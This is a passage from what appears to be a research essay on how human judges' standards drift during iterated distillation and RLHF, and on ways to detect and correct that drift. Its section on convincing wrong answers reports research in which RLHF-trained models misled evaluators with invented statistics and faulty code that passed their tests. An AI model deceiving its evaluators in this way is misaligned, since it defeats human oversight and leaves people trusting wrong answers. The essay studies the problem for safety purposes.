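The spread is the standard deviation of the individual changes. In the Duke study, the shift was 0.44 and the spread about 2.22, so

n ≈ (2.8 × 2.22 / 0.44)² ≈ 200

Each researcher repeated only one rating. If the true shift was 0.44, a study with 63 researchers had only about a one in three chance of detecting it, and would have needed about 200 to detect it reliably. The P value of 0.121 is therefore weak evidence that the researchers' standards stayed the same.

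A team with a single judge could have him rate 200 frozen items twice, assuming his ratings vary as much as the researchers' did. The Duke survey took 20 to 30 minutes for seven ideas, so at that pace 200 items would take him roughly 10 to 14 hours a round. But the researchers gave each idea nine ratings, and a single quick verdict would take far less time. Five judges could also produce 200 repeats by rating 40 items each twice. The result might not hold for other people, but that is usually acceptable because the model is trained to copy those five people's judgments.

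Smaller shifts take many more repeats to detect. A shift of 0.2 points, which was enough to move HCH by a full point in an earlier example, takes nearly 1,000 repeats with the same spread. Even an accurate average can understate S, because S is the largest change on any question.

### Anchor sets for automated judges

Companies that use one language model to score another have a similar problem. When the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the scoring model has changed, perhaps because its vendor updated it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes distinguishing the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already rated. At regular intervals, the scoring model scores a random anchor again, and a program tracks the gap between its scores and the human ratings. The product doesn't affect the anchors, so a change in the gap must come from the scoring model.

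Part of this method would also be useful with human judges, because a team that runs a new significance test every round will eventually get a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. In Li's experiments, retesting after every new score gave a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Li's program instead places imaginary bets that the gap has moved. If the scoring model hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that a stake ever grows to 100 times its starting value is at most 1 in 100, however often anyone checks. The program runs ten bets, one in each direction for each of five criteria, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. This guarantee requires an exact baseline, which the program has in the original model's saved scores. A human judge's first ratings contain random error, so a team using the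 method on human judges would have to allow for it.

Detecting small changes requires many anchors, just as it requires many frozen items. In one test, a real model update shifted the scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and a check after every 20 items, the program detected the update in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and a check after every five items, it detected the update in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another.

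In iterated distillation, anchors could be used to check the predictor that Christiano and colleagues trained to imitate the judge. They can't be used to check the judge, because the human ratings in the anchor set stay the same however much the people who gave them change. Suppose the judge rates a transit design 0.8 in March and would rate it 0.5 in June. In June, a predictor that still gives 0.8 passes the check, while one that has learned from the June answers and gives 0.5 fails, even though it correctly copies the current judge.

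Li calls this problem "anchor staleness" and recommends that people re-rate the anchors from time to time so that they become a valid check on the automated judge again. If the same people re-rate them and the team keeps the old ratings instead of overwriting them, the anchors also work as frozen items and can reveal a change in the humans.

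## Telling learning, fatigue and exposure to model answers apart

Frozen items can show that a judge has changed, but not why. Suppose a judge accepted 60 of 100 saved transit designs in March and accepts 48 of the same designs in June. He may have learned to spot bad passenger forecasts, become tired, or got used to the better designs the model now produces.

### Stricter, sharper or more careless

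An acceptance rate depends on where the judge sets the bar and on how well he can tell good answers from bad ones. To separate the two, a team needs some items whose right answers it already knows, such as forecasts that it can check against what later happened. Suppose it hides 100 sound answers and 100 flawed ones among the judge's ordinary work (the numbers are invented):

| Judge | Sound answers accepted | Flawed answers accepted | d′ |
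|---|---|---|---|
| In March | 80 | 40 | 1.1 |
| Later, if only stricter | 70 | 28 | 1.1 |
| Later, if he has learned | 85 | 30 | 1.6 |
| Later, if careless | 70 | 50 | 0.5 |

The last column is a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart:

d′ = z(share of sound answers accepted) − z(share of flawed answers accepted)

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The stricter judge accepts fewer answers of both kinds, and his d′ stays the same. The judge who has learned makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. The careless judge makes more of both, but he accepts 120 answers, as many as in March, so the problem doesn't show in his acceptance rate.

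### Does a rest restore the judge?

A tired judge may save effort by reading less and falling back on habitual answers. If fatigue caused the change in his judgments, a rest should reverse it.

Online workers who label photographs sometimes get much worse within a single sitting. For the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as frogs and ships. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) compared each worker's first 100 answers with the last 100. The accuracy of 18 workers fell by more than 10 percentage points. If everyone had the average accuracy of 94.9% and made errors at random, we would expect only about one such fall. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures don't explain the drops. Half of the 18 passed the dataset's attention checks, so a team relying on such checks could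 miss the decline.

Still, 18 workers out of 2,571 is less than 1%, and tiredness is only one possible reason. One of them was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got sharply worse, which could equally be boredom. Another fell to about 15% accuracy around the halfway point but returned to the original level later in the same session, which looks more like distraction.

Radiology provides some evidence of recovery from fatigue. Mou and colleagues use an earlier analysis of 117,402 reports by doctors in training, which compared each draft with the final version after a senior doctor's review. The drafts resembled the final versions less as the day went on, with a partial recovery around midday that weakened towards the end of the week. This is what we would expect if tiredness built up over the working week and a lunch break partly relieved it. However, a senior doctor may also reword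 a correct draft, so a draft that differs more from the final version isn't necessarily less accurate.

The most famous evidence is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Two food breaks split each working day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggest that tired judges take the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. In support, they note that favourable rulings took longer (7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2) and needed longer written verdicts.

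The difference in length also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve fatigue. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires but avoids starting a long case just before a break. In the simulation, 36% of all cases deserve a favourable ruling. When five minutes remain, 46% of the unfavourable cases would still fit, but only 12% of the favourable ones. So about 13% of the cases that fit are favourable:

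(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

The judge leaves the long case until after lunch, which raises the share of favourable rulings at the start of the next session. The simulated curve looks much like the real one, including the recovery after lunch.

This explanation works only if the judge can guess roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges didn't know the details of upcoming cases, and Glöckner concedes that foresight is a fairly strong assumption. He also found a downward slope without foresight, because the original analysis dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, which were more often long and favourable. But this slope appeared only if each ruling was slightly correlated with the one before.

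Other critics have questioned the order of the cases. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation.

The effect also seems too large. Glöckner puts it at 1.96 standard deviations, whereas a replication in 23 laboratories found that mental depletion had an effect of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, makes the same objection, and Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, calls the validity of the effect doubtful. The judges may still have tired, but we can't tell from the study how much tiredness changed their rulings. The study also shows that a recovery after a break is weak evidence of fatigue if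 the judge has any influence over which cases come before the break.

A Swedish medical telephone service avoids this problem, because nurses take calls from a common queue and can't choose easier patients before a break. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied 231,076 calls to 174 nurses, and fixed their analysis before they had access to the data. In the early afternoon, nurses who had worked for an average of 6.5 hours answered the same stream of patients as nurses who had worked for 0.6 hours. If fatigue mattered, the tired nurses should have rated cases as more urgent, to be on the safe side, or chosen their own most common rating more often. Andersson and colleagues found neither effect, either in this comparison or in a second one between calls just before and just after a break. In each of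 the four main tests, the data were over 22 times as probable under no effect as under an effect in the predicted direction.

In their earlier pilot data, urgency ratings did vary with the time of day in a way that looked like fatigue, but they set this comparison aside because different patients call at different times. The same doubt applies to *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021), which examined 26,501 loan applications and found that officers at a bank approved fewer around midday than early or late in the day. The officers may have recovered over lunch, or the midday applications may have differed from the others.

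The nurses' results make a large shift in standards seem unlikely in that kind of work. They are weaker evidence about accuracy, because the tests covered the nurses' ratings, not whether they were correct. A tired nurse could have made more errors in both directions, like the careless judge in the table, without changing the average rating. The nurses also averaged nearly five minutes between calls, and a judge who reads long answers back to back might not have that break.

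A team running iterated distillation should decide at random which frozen items the judge sees before a rest and which after it, because otherwise a difference between the two sittings may come from the items. The team should also record how long the judge had worked before each judgment. Tiredness adds errors to the training data even if it is the same in every round, but it causes drift between rounds only if the workload changes, for example because the model's answers get longer as it improves.

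### Criteria that change during the grading

People often don't know what they want from an answer until they have read a few. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine professionals who build products with language models. The participants used a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic checks, and they graded a sample of a model's outputs as good or bad so that the tool could choose checks that matched their grades. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out those criteria. Even participants who graded some outputs before writing any criteria later revised their criteria, and participants sometimes went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

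People who correct their own earlier grades evidently think the new ones are better, but the change may not be learning. Shankar and colleagues also found that some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs the person had read. Someone who read different outputs might have ended up with different criteria and been just as confident in them.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) studied experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching, and ordinary people who had sought such experts' help. Each person wrote evaluation criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised them after reading a model's answer. Five language models did the same. The criteria changed between the two stages. In the second stage, the experts, ordinary people and models all based criteria on features explicitly present in the answer, which made their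 lists more alike.

This convergence can be read in at least two ways. The answers may have helped people state standards they already had, as when a dietitian sees a meal plan with too much salt and remembers a rule she has known for years but forgot to write down. Or the answers may simply have drawn everyone's attention to whatever they contained and away from what they left out. The study gives some support to both readings. Experts wrote criteria in response to errors and lay people in response to gaps, which requires some idea of what a good answer would look like. The language models did neither, and Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria written by models may be overfitted to flawed answers.

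A team can tell learning from exposure to model answers by trying the judge's new criteria on material the model didn't write. Suppose the judge starts to insist on hourly passenger forecasts after reading 500 of the model's transit reports. The team gives him old reports by human planners about lines that have since opened. If the new demand helps him identify the reports whose forecasts proved right, he has learned something about transit. Otherwise, he may only have learned what the model's reports look like.

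Learning should persist after a rest and raise d′ on items that the model didn't write. Each test should use new known-answer items, drawn at random from a large pool, because a judge who sees an item twice may remember the answer.

### When bad answers become rare

As a model improves, the judge sees fewer terrible answers, and this alone may change his idea of a bad one. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues published experiments on this effect, which they call prevalence-induced concept change. In one, people looked at a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. When the experimenters made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. It happened even when the experimenters warned people about the effect or paid them to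 resist it.

A judge who rejects the worst fifth of the answers he has seen lately becomes stricter as the model improves. If the answers in March range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, he rejects anything below 20. If the answers in June range evenly from 40 to 100, he rejects anything below 52. An answer of quality 45 would pass in March and fail in June, although the answer hasn't changed and the judge is neither tired nor better informed. His rejection rate would be 20% in both months. The nearly level rejection rate on Chatbot Arena fits this pattern, though other explanations would fit it too.

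This kind of exposure affects the judge through the mix of good and bad answers he sees, whatever their content. A team could test for it by putting some of the early model's bad answers back into his daily work. If the mix has raised his standard, the standard should fall again.

The content of the answers can also influence the judge. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people to judge whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad overall. People leaned slightly towards "sad". A neural network trained on their answers leaned further in the same direction, and people who then worked with the network became more biased than they had been at the start. The bias didn't grow in this way when people worked with other people's answers instead. The sequence resembles a round of distillation followed by another round of judging. In a separate task, though, working with an accurate algorithm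 made people more accurate.

Quick judgements of dots and faces are very different from an expert's reading of a transit report. The convergence that Szymanski and colleagues found is closer to a judge's real work, but comparing people's criteria before and after they read the answer can't separate what they learned from how the answer influenced them.

The two kinds of exposure can have opposite effects. Seeing answers improve makes a judge harsher, whereas growing used to the model's style may make him more lenient towards it. A team therefore can't recognise exposure from the direction of the change, and has to compare the judge with people who haven't been reading the model's answers. Those people should spend the same hours on similar material, or the comparison will also include the effects of practice. They may be hard to find, since new judges may already have used better models elsewhere,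 as the harsher newcomers on Chatbot Arena perhaps had.

### Convincing wrong answers

A judge who has not changed can still approve more of a model's wrong answers if the model gets better at producing ones he finds convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with people who had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a computer program. Some answers came from a model before training on human feedback, and others from the same model afterwards. (During training, an automatic score stood in for the human ratings.) The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose in all three experiments:

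| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, score from ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, score from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, score from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People also approved of the trained model's answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often overall, although the answers were hardly more likely to be right.

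The evaluators didn't know which version had produced an answer, so a general change in their standards should have affected both versions. They also didn't put less effort into judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the stories for both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The answers themselves had changed. The trained model backed up wrong answers with invented statistics or a more consistent argument. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator thought to write.

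In the notation of the earlier sections, H is the same but its input has changed. In the split between the target's two movements, the 11 points that the new model added in the transit example could therefore reflect better information or more convincing mistakes. Frozen items don't show which, because they contain only old answers. A team that found no drift on its frozen items might conclude that the rise in approval was real progress, when the model had only become more persuasive.

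There is some doubt about how readily ordinary training produces this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model had seen only the opening of each story during training. By their estimate, the opening was too short to settle the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. The program that scored the answers hadn't seen the story at all. A model trained under these conditions can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

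Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three experiments, with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore can't be the only reason for that pattern.

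The criticism weakens the claim that standard training misleads people, at least for the story task. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators still accepted many more wrong answers from one version than from the other. In iterated distillation, too, the judge often has to rely on a subanswer he can't check, and a convincing mistake in it would get through.

Deception may cause a real change in the judge. Suppose the model writes a report with an invented statistic that persuades him that longer trains never cause delays. At first this affects only his rating of that report. If he remembers the claim and applies it to an old report that never mentions it, his answer to a frozen item has changed, and the false belief has become part of H.

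### One test for all the causes

A team with enough judges can look for all these effects at once. In this invented example, twenty judges rate the frozen items and a first set of known-answer items in round 1, when everyone is rested. The team then randomly assigns ten judges to work with the model for the next ten rounds and the other ten to spend the same hours on reports by human planners.

After round 10, every judge rates the frozen items again. They rate a random half of the items at the end of a long day and the other half after two days off, and half of the judges do the rested sitting first. Each sitting also includes new known-answer items that the model didn't write.

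| Judges | Frozen items accepted | Sound answers accepted | Flawed answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, round 1, rested | 60% | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| Without the model, rested | 56% | 82% | 32% | 1.4 |
| Without the model, tired | 51% | 74% | 32% | 1.1 |
| With the model, rested | 48% | 72% | 22% | 1.4 |
| With the model, tired | 43% | 64% | 22% | 1.1 |

Tired judges who have worked with the model accept 17 points fewer of the frozen items than they did in round 1. The table splits this into three parts:

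- Fatigue: 43 − 48 = −5 points. The change disappears after two days off, and the tired judges' d′ is lower, because they reject more sound answers without catching more flawed ones.
- Practice: 56 − 60 = −4 points. Judges who never saw the model also became a little stricter. The change survives the rest and d′ has risen from 1.1 to 1.4, so they have learned something.
- Exposure: (48 − 60) − (56 − 60) = −8 points. Only the judges who worked with the model show this change. Their d′ is no better than the other group's, so they have raised the bar without becoming better at telling good from bad.

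The 8-point difference is an uncertain estimate. If individual changes within each group have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the difference is 8 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 3.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −15 to −1. With five judges in each group instead of ten, the interval would include zero.

To test for deception, the team then collects the round-10 model's flawed answers to questions that the early model also got wrong, and shows both models' flawed answers to all the judges. Suppose the group without the model accepts 32% of the early model's flawed answers and 55% of the new ones, while the group with the model accepts 22% and 45%. Acceptance rises by 23 percentage points in both groups, so the new mistakes are harder to catch even for judges the model has had no chance to influence. If acceptance had risen only in the group with the model,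 its members would more likely have come to trust that model. This step has to come last because it exposes the comparison group to the model.

### Where the causes stay mixed

A change that persists after two days off may still be fatigue, because two days may be too short a rest for a judge who has overworked for six months. The test would then misclassify his exhaustion as an effect of practice or exposure. Checking his d′ would help, because exhaustion should lower it, but a gain from learning could hide the drop.

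Judges may also learn from the model. If the judges who worked with it had reached a d′ of 1.8 while the others stayed at 1.4, the first group would have learned through exposure to its answers, and it would make no sense to ask how many points are due to exposure and how many to learning. The known-answer items would still show that the influence had been useful, at least on questions of that kind.

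Many of the judge's questions have no known answer, such as how many minutes of extra waiting a cheaper transit line is worth. If the judge used to accept five minutes and now accepts eight, a rest can rule out tiredness and a comparison group can reveal the model's influence. But d′ has no meaning without known answers, so the test can't establish whether he has thought more carefully about the question or merely absorbed the model's view.

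The causes can also strengthen one another. For example, a judge who is tired at the end of the day might rely more on the model's answer. In the invented table, both groups lose the same 5 points to fatigue, so the separate effects simply add up. If one group had lost 5 points and the other 12, the exposure effect would differ between rested and tired judges, and the team would have to report both figures.

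Learning, fatigue and exposure to model answers are hardest to tell apart when the process has only one judge. The team can measure his fatigue and any gain in accuracy by having him rest, judge old items again and answer questions with known answers. But it can't compare him with a judge who hasn't read the model's answers. If he grows stricter while his d′ stays level, the team can't tell whether reading those answers caused the change or whether he would have grown stricter anyway.

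## Keeping the human's judgement constant, or correcting for the change

A team can limit the change in its judge, or remove the change's effect from the training data, without knowing its cause. The easiest place to start is with how the judge works.

### Workers who see only one page

Ought is a research organisation that has tested ways to split up mental work. Its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a judge, H, who has almost nothing to remember. H is a worker who has 15 minutes for a short task and sees only a workspace, which is a page showing the question, the subquestions so far and their answers. Each subquestion goes to another worker with a similar page. Information passes from one task to the next only if someone writes it down.

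A worker whose clock is stopped while they wait for a subanswer gets extra time to think. Ought prefers to have one worker handle the page up to the first subquestion, a second worker continue to the next one, and so on. The second worker loses anything that the first had in mind but didn't write down. Ought also wants people to be able to ask an earlier worker follow-up questions. But it concedes that "Humans are not functional data structures", meaning that a person can't be saved and reopened unchanged many times, as a list can in a program. It therefore saves the page instead, and hopes that different workers who read it will think roughly alike.

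This design prevents a worker's memory of one part of a task from affecting another part. For example, a worker who found a transit design elegant can't let that sway the cost estimate, because someone else makes the estimate. But a worker who has read 500 model answers still uses whatever they taught him when he reads the next page. The workspace controls which question and subanswers he sees, but it doesn't control his history, h_n, which keeps growing.

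Ought even encouraged such learning. In 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions in which groups of seven to ten people split up questions, mostly from a reading test, usually with 90 seconds per page. The participants discussed strategy in a chat and built a shared document of good ways to split questions. Ought (2018) concluded that it wanted a mostly persistent group that "can acquire expertise". Encouraging learning makes sense when testing whether splitting works at all, but it changes H between sessions, and the workspaces don't record the change.

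A short break between pages probably wouldn't remove the effect of exposure either, because whatever made Chatbot Arena voters stricter built up slowly. Chatbot Arena chooses which models each voter sees, so *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* could test whether people judge more harshly just after seeing a strong model, and found that they didn't. For every 100 points of extra strength in the previous comparison, the share of "both are bad" votes changed by −0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09.

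Short turns also make the work take longer. Ought's groups needed at least one to two hours for reading-comprehension questions that take one person five to ten minutes. In another experiment, *solving math problems by relay*, people each worked on a programming problem for ten minutes and passed on their notes. One player sometimes spent the entire turn reading what others had tried. The players solved 4 of 40 problems in 281 attempts, although Ought notes that some players couldn't have solved the problems alone.

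### New workers and stored answers

Regularly replacing the workers gets rid of tiredness and of habits they picked up on the job, but people differ in how they judge. Ought (2020) split 49 arguments about film reviews into steps and showed each step to at least four people who saw none of the other steps. Their ratings of the same step varied widely, so the results depended on how Ought combined them. When it used nearly the lowest rating for each step and a low pass mark, 90% of the claims it accepted were true. When it used a rating a quarter of the way up and a higher pass mark, 60% were true.

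Differences between workers can look like drift. If individual standards have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average standard of four randomly chosen workers typically lies 5 points from the pool's average. With 25 workers, the distance is 2 points. A large random panel therefore gives a steadier H, provided that the pool doesn't change. Arena's newcomers were stricter each month, which suggests that the pool may change.

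A team can also store each answer and reuse it whenever the same page comes up, so that the answer never drifts. Ought makes such matches more common by hiding details behind pointers, which a worker may open or leave closed. If he answers without opening a pointer, his answer holds for anything behind it. In Ought's program Affable, which worked this way, people worked through two small expressions in a simple programming language, and the stored steps were then enough to evaluate every later expression.

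Those steps were mechanical. In the transit example, the team could store the judge's first step, which is to ask about usefulness, cost and risks whatever the two designs are. It could seldom store his last step, because each new model gives different subanswers and he has to weigh each new set. So stored answers preserve how the judge splits questions better than how he makes trade-offs, where his values matter most.

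### A frozen copy of the judge

The predictor in the 2018 experiment learned to imitate the judge's moves. A team could train such a predictor on the first judge's work, save it and use it in every later round, which would keep H constant.

The copy will make some mistakes, so suppose its answers differ from the first judge's by at most q points on the same material. The copy's HCH is then at most q/(1 − c) points from HCH_0, by the same reasoning used earlier for a shift in the judge. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, this is 2.5 points. If a human judge shifts by one point, their HCH could be 5 points from HCH_0. The copy has the tighter bound whenever q is smaller than the human's shift.

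q tends to grow because the copy was trained on the judge's reactions to early, clumsy subanswers, and later models produce subanswers unlike those. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for Meta's chatbot. The models that predicted human preferences soon became less accurate unless they were also trained on the newest chatbot's answers. Training against a frozen copy makes the problem worse, because the model learns to produce whatever the copy overrates.

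Updating the copy requires new human answers, and by then the human has changed. The team also can't measure q properly on the new material. If the copy and the current judge disagree about a kind of report that didn't exist in round 1, either the copy has made a mistake or the judge has changed, and the team can't ask the round 1 judge to find out which.

Freezing has another drawback if the aim is to serve people as they are now. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that a system that never uses later feedback makes errors in proportion to how long it runs, even if the person's preference switches only once. With 100 rounds, two possible actions and a switch at a random moment, the best such a system can do is change its action halfway through, and it is still wrong in 25 rounds on average. A system that updates after its first error is wrong about once. If the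 team's target is the first judge, however, freezing causes no errors here, because a system that keeps to the original action always does what that judge wanted.

### An AI judge with written principles

An AI judge can apply a written standard instead of imitating one person. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early version, in which a language model compared two answers to a harmful request and chose the better one according to a principle in plain English. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, though people still labelled helpfulness.

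If the model's weights, the instructions and the principles stay the same, the judge stays the same apart from random variation. Any change in the standard has to be an edit to a file, with a date and an author. However, the model still has to interpret the principles. If one of them says that a cheaper line must not cause "unreasonable" delays, the model has to decide whether six minutes is unreasonable, and the team has frozen that interpretation along with the text.

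Developers now expect to use AI in oversight because people alone won't be able to keep up. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind doesn't rely purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems, since supervision gets harder as the capability gap between model and overseer grows. The same argument counts against freezing an AI judge for long, because a judge from round 1 will be weak compared with the model of round 30. Replacing it with a stronger judge changes H.

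A commercial chatbot's judgments can also change while its name stays the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had commercial chatbots score the same items repeatedly for a month. The typical difference between Mistral's scores on two days grew from 0.67 to about 1.0 as the days got further apart, mostly because of one mid-month system change. For Gemini and the Claude models, scores 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62. Scores from different chatbots on the same day differed more, by 0.67 to 0.88. A team that wants a fixed AI judge should therefore keep its own copy of the weights and turn off web search.

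### Asking which answer is better

On Arena in 2024, voters' choices between two answers held steady while their standard for an acceptable answer rose. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* explains the difference with a model in which a voter sees answers of quality q_a and q_b and has a threshold r. He rejects both if the better one falls below r, and otherwise picks the better one. Raising r can therefore make him reject more pairs, but it doesn't change which answer he picks from the pairs he still accepts.

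Comparisons don't protect against carelessness or a change in what the judge cares about. Suppose design A scores 8 for cost and 4 for waiting times, while B scores 5 and 8. A judge who gives cost 60% of the weight and waiting times 40% prefers A, by 6.4 to 6.2. If he later reverses the weights, he prefers B, by 6.8 to 5.6.

A team that already has absolute scores can turn them into comparisons. *Pref-GUIDE* takes ten consecutive scores, given over five seconds of coaching, and compares every pair, for up to 45 comparisons. It ignores gaps smaller than 5% of the scale. The method assumes the coach's standard stays constant for those five seconds.

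Suppose a judge scores two answers 60 and 70 in March. By June he has become 15 points harsher, and he scores two others 50 and 58. On the March scale these would be 65 and 73, so the last answer is the best of the four, but the raw scores rank it third. Comparing answers only within each month orders each pair correctly, but it gives no comparison between March's 70 and June's 58. If a judge needs an hour per report, a window of ten verdicts could last more than a week, and his standard may well change in that time.

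Asking a judge which of two options is better can't replace asking whether an option is good enough. If two proposed tunnels would both flood, a judge who has to choose between them will favour the one that floods less, even though neither is good enough. The question in the counting example, how many items are acceptable, can't be rephrased as a comparison.

One remedy is to save a design that the first judge considered only just acceptable, and ask whether each new design is at least as good. This suggestion follows from the voter model above. The threshold for acceptance then stays the same even if the judge's standards rise. The team needs a suitable reference design for each kind of question, and a judge whose priorities have changed may still choose differently.

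### Correcting old and new verdicts

If the judge's ratings of the frozen items have shifted, the team can subtract that shift from the judge's current ratings. For example, if the frozen items now score 6 points lower than in round 1, a new design that the judge rates 58 gets a corrected rating of 64. A similar subtraction removed most of the drift on Arena.

With 63 repeats as variable as those in the Duke study, the correction has a standard error of 2.22/√63 ≈ 0.28 points. Every label in the round receives the same error, so collecting more labels doesn't average it out. With c = 0.8, an error of 0.28 in the labels can move the final answers by 0.28/0.2 = 1.4 points. With 200 repeats, that shift falls to about 0.8 points.

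Subtracting the average change also works only if the judge's scores have shifted equally for every report. Suppose half of the frozen reports contain bad forecasts, and he has learned to mark those down by 12 points while scoring the others as before. The average change is −6. If the team adds 6 points to every new report's score, the sound reports end up 6 points above the old standard and the flawed ones 6 points below it.

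Alternatively, the judge can relabel the old training answers so that all the labels reflect his present standard. This corrects for uneven changes in his judgement, but relabelling 10,000 answers at five minutes each takes about 833 hours. He could save time by starting with the borderline cases.

When an answer at the bottom of a tree changes, the answers above it may have to change too. In Ought's design, whenever a worker revises an answer, the program marks the page that used it as "stale", and somebody has to look at that page again. If the judge revises today's passenger count, the forecast becomes stale, then perhaps the rating for usefulness and the choice of design. The workers can leave the other branches alone. Ought proposed this for improving answers in general, but it would work just as well when the judge's standard changes.

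### Giving recent labels more weight

A team that pools labels from many rounds can count the old ones for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add such weights to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. If the label dates from step t and the present is step T, its weight is

γ^(T − t − 1)

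where γ is between 0 and 1. Training then minimises

−Σ γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(h)

Here h measures how much more the new model favours the preferred answer than a reference model does, and σ turns h into a probability. When γ = 1, every label counts equally, as in the ordinary method.

Suppose a judge labels the same number of pairs in each of ten rounds. He prefers cheap designs to fast ones in rounds 1 to 7 and fast ones in rounds 8 to 10. With T = 11, the weights work out as follows:

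| γ | Weight of a round-1 label | Share of weight on "fast" | Equivalent number of equally weighted rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 42% | 9.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 68% | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 88% | 3.0 |

With γ = 0.5, the model follows the judge's new preference, but its training data are as noisy as if he had labelled only three rounds (last column).

Son and colleagues derive a value for γ from a limit B on how far the preferences move in total:

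γ = 1 − √(B/(pT))

where p is the number of parameters in their simplified model. With B = 2, p = 8 and T = 100, γ is 0.95. A team would seldom know B, but the choice may not need much precision. In a small simulation with 100 steps, accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. Dropping all labels older than a cut-off also worked, but it was slower to train and more sensitive to the choice of cut-off.

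They then tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter language model. When they switched late in the data from one automatic labeller to another that disagreed with it on most pairs, weighting improved accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points. When the labels moved gradually from American survey opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, accuracy was above 60% with weighting and about 55% without it. Without drift, weighting did no harm.

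All the drift was artificial. In one set of tests, Son and colleagues used the date of the switch to choose γ, but a real team would have to estimate that date, perhaps from frozen items. Son and colleagues also tried adding the time step to each prompt so that the model could learn how preferences depend on the date. This hardly helped, which is discouraging for training a model on the judge's history as well as the question.

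When only some of a team's judges change, age weighting still discounts everyone's old labels. *PEARL* (2026) studies selective forgetting for such cases, also in simulation. After 75% of the simulated users had reversed their preferences over three periods, its method ended 3.6 points ahead of a simpler one.

Unlike the frozen copy, age weighting makes the model follow the latest judge. Son and colleagues point out that the weights could instead centre on another date, so a team could target the judge of round 1 or round 5. In either case, the weights affect only the labels, so they can't remove an old standard that arrives through the subanswers, as H_6's threshold did in the counting example.

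### Changing the timetable

Companies that train chatbots on human feedback have long collected fresh labels for each round. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic updated its models roughly every week with new human comparisons. Touvron and colleagues also gathered comparisons in weekly batches, using the latest version of Llama 2's chatbot. Both teams wanted labels for the kind of answers the current model gives, but each fresh batch also reflects the labellers' standards that week. The labellers compared finished answers and didn't split questions among copies of the model, so these projects don't show how standards would mix in iterated distillation.

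With fewer, longer rounds, the judge has fewer new models to get used to, and more labels per round reduce random error. But his standard can change during a long round, and the last d + 1 rounds take longer. Those rounds matter most because, if the questions are well-founded and the copying is perfect, they determine every final answer.

The team should therefore complete the last d + 1 rounds quickly. As Robert's result on switches suggests, it can save a lot of time by giving the judge questions of only one depth per round, from depth 0 upwards. Each new model also keeps the answers from earlier rounds.

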